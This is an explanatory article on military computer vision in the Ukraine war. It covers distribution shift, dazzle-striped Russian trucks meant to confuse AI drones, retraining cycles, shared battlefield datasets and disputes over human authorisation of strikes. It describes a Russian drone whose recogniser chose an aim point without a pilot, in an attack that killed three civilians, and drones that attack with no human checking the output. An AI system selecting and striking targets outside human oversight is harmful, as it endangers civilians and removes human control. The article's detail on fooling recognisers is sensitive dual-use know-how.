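The Avengers team met its first large distribution shift in 2022. It had trained models to follow Russian columns using footage from fixed cameras beside main roads. CSIS reports that these models became less useful when Russian forces left northern Ukraine. Vehicles stopped driving freely past the cameras, and the drone footage that replaced the roadside footage showed them at different angles, resolutions and sizes. It is unclear how much accuracy the models lost because of the new viewpoint, since they would have become less useful anyway once vehicles stopped using those roads.

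The team responded by training small models for footage from particular drones or satellites, and has found them much more accurate than a single model for everything. The small models also run on cheap chips and are quick to retrain. Labellers record details such as resolution and season, so a drone maker can ask for training footage that matches its camera and flying height. This approach is nearly the opposite of what worked for chairs and other everyday objects, where the gains came from training on huge and varied collections. It reduces the shift instead of making the models more robust to it, and it works only as long as each model is used on the kind of footage it was made for.

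The team tests on a separate collection that includes tanks in other colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone nets. This collection is a harder test than held-out frames from the training footage, although it covers the same war.

### Striped trucks

By early June 2026, photographs were circulating of Russian Ural and KAMAZ trucks with stripes across their bodies, wheels and tyres. Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* compares the stripes to the dazzle paint that the artist Norman Wilkinson devised in 1917, which made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed. Ukraine had been attacking supply vehicles far behind the front. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, summarising a report in The Telegraph, reports that such strikes increased fourfold between February and May. One of the weapons was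 the Hornet, an American drone whose software can reportedly flag possible targets for an operator.

Two experts told RFE/RL why the paint might affect image recognition. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy said that a model learns to connect colours, patterns and textures with labels. For Russian vehicles, forest green and the painted letter Z would be obvious cues, so an unfamiliar pattern should affect detection. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin called the striped trucks "out of distribution" because they no longer resemble the training images.

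Both reasoned from how such models generally work, and neither cited a test. Other analysts doubted that the paint would achieve much. The Ukrainian site Defense Express, which The Telegraph quoted, expected little effect on a human operator, who might not even notice the stripes through a thermal camera. The paint also makes a truck more conspicuous to people. A simple tracker should be unaffected, since it copies whatever pattern the truck has at lock-on. Any effect would therefore be mainly on the software that finds and marks the truck.

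Laboratory results on camouflage don't settle the question, because Stein and colleagues tested foliage, netting and multi-spectral covers, mostly in close-ups taken from the ground. The nearest thing to evidence from the war is a 2024 remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command. The Russian air force had put tyres on the wings of some of its parked aircraft. Moore said that many computer vision models had difficulty recognising aircraft with tyres on their wings, but RFE/RL quotes no figures for that either.

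Ukraine could probably measure the effect of the stripes by comparing how often its models marked striped and plain trucks in similar footage. It has good reason not to publish the result, because the Russian army could use it to decide whether to keep painting stripes. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology programme, told RFE/RL only that both sides were adapting continuously.

### How fast the models can follow

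Humphreys expects retraining and repainting to alternate. Engineers would need thousands of images of the new paint to retrain the model, and the Russians could then change the pattern. A truck with black and white swirls had already appeared by the time he spoke. If retraining took one week, the model would be out of date a quarter of the time if a new pattern arrived every four weeks, and all of the time if one arrived every week.

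CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers retrain recognition models frequently, but the only specific interval it gives is for a system that recognises sound. Zvook uses a network of microphones to identify drones and missiles by their noise. When a new weapon appears, Zvook's team needs about a week to collect enough recordings for training, and then updates every station remotely. Gathering training images of repainted trucks could take longer, because the trucks must first appear in footage and someone must label them. Image editing might shorten the wait, as it did for camouflage in the TNO study, but the traces it leaves can mislead a detector.

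The cycle of repainting and retraining may also weaken with time. Once the training set contains army trucks in green, stripes and swirls, paint predicts the label less well and shape becomes the more useful cue. Camus and colleagues relied on the same effect when they randomised the ground in simulated radar images. A fifth pattern might therefore reduce accuracy less than the first did, but this remains to be tested on trucks.

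### Half a million hours of video

By December 2024, a Ukrainian non-profit system called OCHI had gathered two million hours of video from more than 15,000 drone crews, its founder told Reuters in a story carried by ThePrint. In March 2026, Ukraine's government opened its battlefield data to allies who want to train drone software, Reuters reported in *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* (2026).

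Developers get access through Avengers Labs, which holds five million labelled frames. Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, says they are offered more than two million hours of footage, with over five terabytes added every day. Ritters may be confusing two collections, since two million hours was already OCHI's figure in 2024. The difference matters because recognisers are ordinarily trained on labelled images. At 30 frames a second, five million frames make 46 hours of continuous film, although frames picked from many flights are far more varied than 46 hours from a single flight.

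A second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, supplies daylight and thermal images of aerial targets in different weather and at different times of day. More than 100 companies use it, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The government wants computer vision on every drone at the front.

The largest labelled collection on offer comes from the American labelling company Enabled Intelligence. DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (June 2026) reported that the company was making more than 500,000 hours of video available for training. Only approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries can get it, and the article names no model trained on it. The company's chief executive, Peter Kant, did not disclose where the footage came from, so outsiders can't tell which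 drones recorded it or which months and parts of the front it covers.

Britain became the first foreign government with access to Avengers Labs under an agreement signed on 24 August. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that up to a dozen British companies will be able to train models there. They can't download the data, which Ukraine anonymises and releases after a delay to protect its soldiers. Because of the delay, foreign engineers will see a new paint scheme later than Ukrainian engineers do.

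### Using the footage somewhere else

The footage can't contain jungle, where Project Maven's models did so badly in the Philippines, although Kant told DefenseScoop that it contains "every weather condition, every terrain type".

Much of the footage should still be useful in another war. It shows vehicles from above, in thermal images and poor video, half hidden or burnt out. Web photographs rarely cover these conditions, and earlier models performed poorly in them, as Maven's did on tanks without turrets. Engineers could pretrain a model on this footage and then fine-tune it on a smaller set of local pictures.

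More hours of footage from the same front are a poor substitute for those local pictures. An hour of film at 30 frames per second has 108,000 frames, but if the camera stays over one field, they all show that field. Beery and colleagues found that extra camera-trap images from known locations hardly improved accuracy at new ones. A second war might also involve vehicles that are rare or absent in Ukraine, and a classifier without an "unknown" option would assign each of them to a class it was trained on.

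Ukraine and Russia both use T-72s, so the label "enemy tank" depends on markings, location or other intelligence as well as on the tank itself. An army whose allies also use T-72s may need a different label for the same image. This is concept shift, and training on more Ukrainian footage cannot correct it.

Engineers who want to use Ukrainian footage elsewhere need to know how useful a Ukrainian frame is for training compared with a local one. Torralba and Efros made this kind of comparison for cars from different collections. Doing the same for Ukrainian footage would require labelled film from the other place, with which engineers could compare a model trained in Avengers Labs and one trained locally. The question already has practical relevance, since a defence source told Janes (2026) that Britain was considering the data for "decision support and target identification functions".

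A transfer from Ukraine to Britain is already under way, though it doesn't involve images. According to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*, a British company will use Ukrainian data in a system that turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors to guard a defence site in Britain. The announcement includes no accuracy figures for either country.

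### Military buses and school buses

A recogniser that misses a striped truck has generalised too little. De Cubber also warned of the opposite error, generalising too much. An army that trains a model on military buses, he said, wouldn't want it to detect school buses as well.

Correcting one of these errors can make the other worse. The Ukrainian drones search for army trucks on roads that civilians also use, and the two kinds of truck may have the same shape. In that case, much of the visible difference between them is in their paint and markings. A model that has learned to ignore paint will be better at finding a striped army truck, but it may also mark more civilian trucks. Even a low error rate matters when most traffic is civilian. On a road with 19 civilian trucks for every military one, a recogniser that finds 90% of the military trucks and wrongly marks 10% of the civilian ones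 will mark about two civilian trucks for each military truck it finds.

Engineers can train a classifier to recognize civilian vehicles as separate classes. The Ukrainian company ZIR does something like this. According to CSIS, ZIR's software identifies civilian cars and minivans, among other objects. But even when the software labels a minivan correctly, the image may not show whether it is carrying soldiers or a family.

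### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone exploded in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. They were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Kramer (2026) reported the case in The New York Times in August. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which summarises the investigation, people launched the drone towards a petrol station, and software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks chose the aim point. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

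On this account, the victims died because the drone flew into a building on its way to a civilian site that people had selected, not because the software mistook those killed for a target. The recogniser may have worked as its makers intended, so better training pictures would not have saved them.

The evidence that no pilot was involved is fairly strong but comes mostly from Ukrainian officials. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which emitted radio signals. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* adds that investigators found no remote-control antennas, and that the drone's unencrypted memory held terrain images and code listing the kinds of object to attack. Nvidia confirmed only that the photographed computers were its products. The code shows what the software could select as a target, but it is weaker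 evidence of what the software did select on that flight.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Her claim is narrower than some headlines because it covers only Russian drones and civilian deaths. It also distinguishes this attack from earlier ones. Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?* reports that in those attacks a pilot had to confirm the target and AI mainly steered the last part of the flight.

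### Who authorises a strike

Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL that Ukrainian drone strikes are "always authorized by a human". Quantum Systems, a German drone supplier with a plant in Kyiv, told CSIS that human oversight keeps ethical judgements and final decisions with people. Oversight also has a practical benefit, because an operator can correct some of the mistakes that a recogniser makes on unfamiliar pictures. Humphreys points out, for example, that a person easily sees through dazzle paint.

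That protection depends on the operator checking the target properly. The Hornet's design could let one person supervise several drones, and software can report high confidence when it is wrong, as it did in the US Air Force trial. Authorisation also covers only what the operator saw at lock-on. If the link then fails, nobody can intervene when the tracker drifts to another vehicle.

Public statements about autonomy in this war conflict, partly because they date from different times.

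| When stated | Claim | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The battlefield has no truly autonomous systems yet | CSIS, from interviews |
| April 2026 | Russia has probably used a fully autonomous system in combat | Bondar, of CSIS |
| About June 2026 | A person authorises every Ukrainian drone strike | Brave1's spokesman |
| August 2026 | Ukraine recently tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea | Mykhailo Fedorov, former defence minister |
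| August 2026 | Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode in 2024 | Tom's Hardware |

The April claim, from CSIS's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*, and the 2025 claim could both be true, since Russia may have fielded its system in between. The report of killings in 2024 is harder to reconcile with the 2025 claim, unless the two use "autonomy" differently. CSIS reserved the term for systems that can pursue a goal in complex and unpredictable surroundings. US policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A quadcopter that attacks whatever its recogniser marks would meet the US definition but could fall short of CSIS's stricter one. Ukraine has no legal definition of its own.

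Brave1's assurance is also hard to reconcile with Fedorov's account of the Crimean tests, unless sending a drone to a chosen area counts as authorising the strike. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence lists among the most common uses of models trained on Avengers data a mode in which a drone enters an assigned area, detects a target by itself and acts on its mission instructions. ZIR and The Fourth Law are both working towards drones that need no pilot after launch. With such a drone, a person approves a place and perhaps a list of object types, but nobody checks the recogniser's output before the drone attacks.
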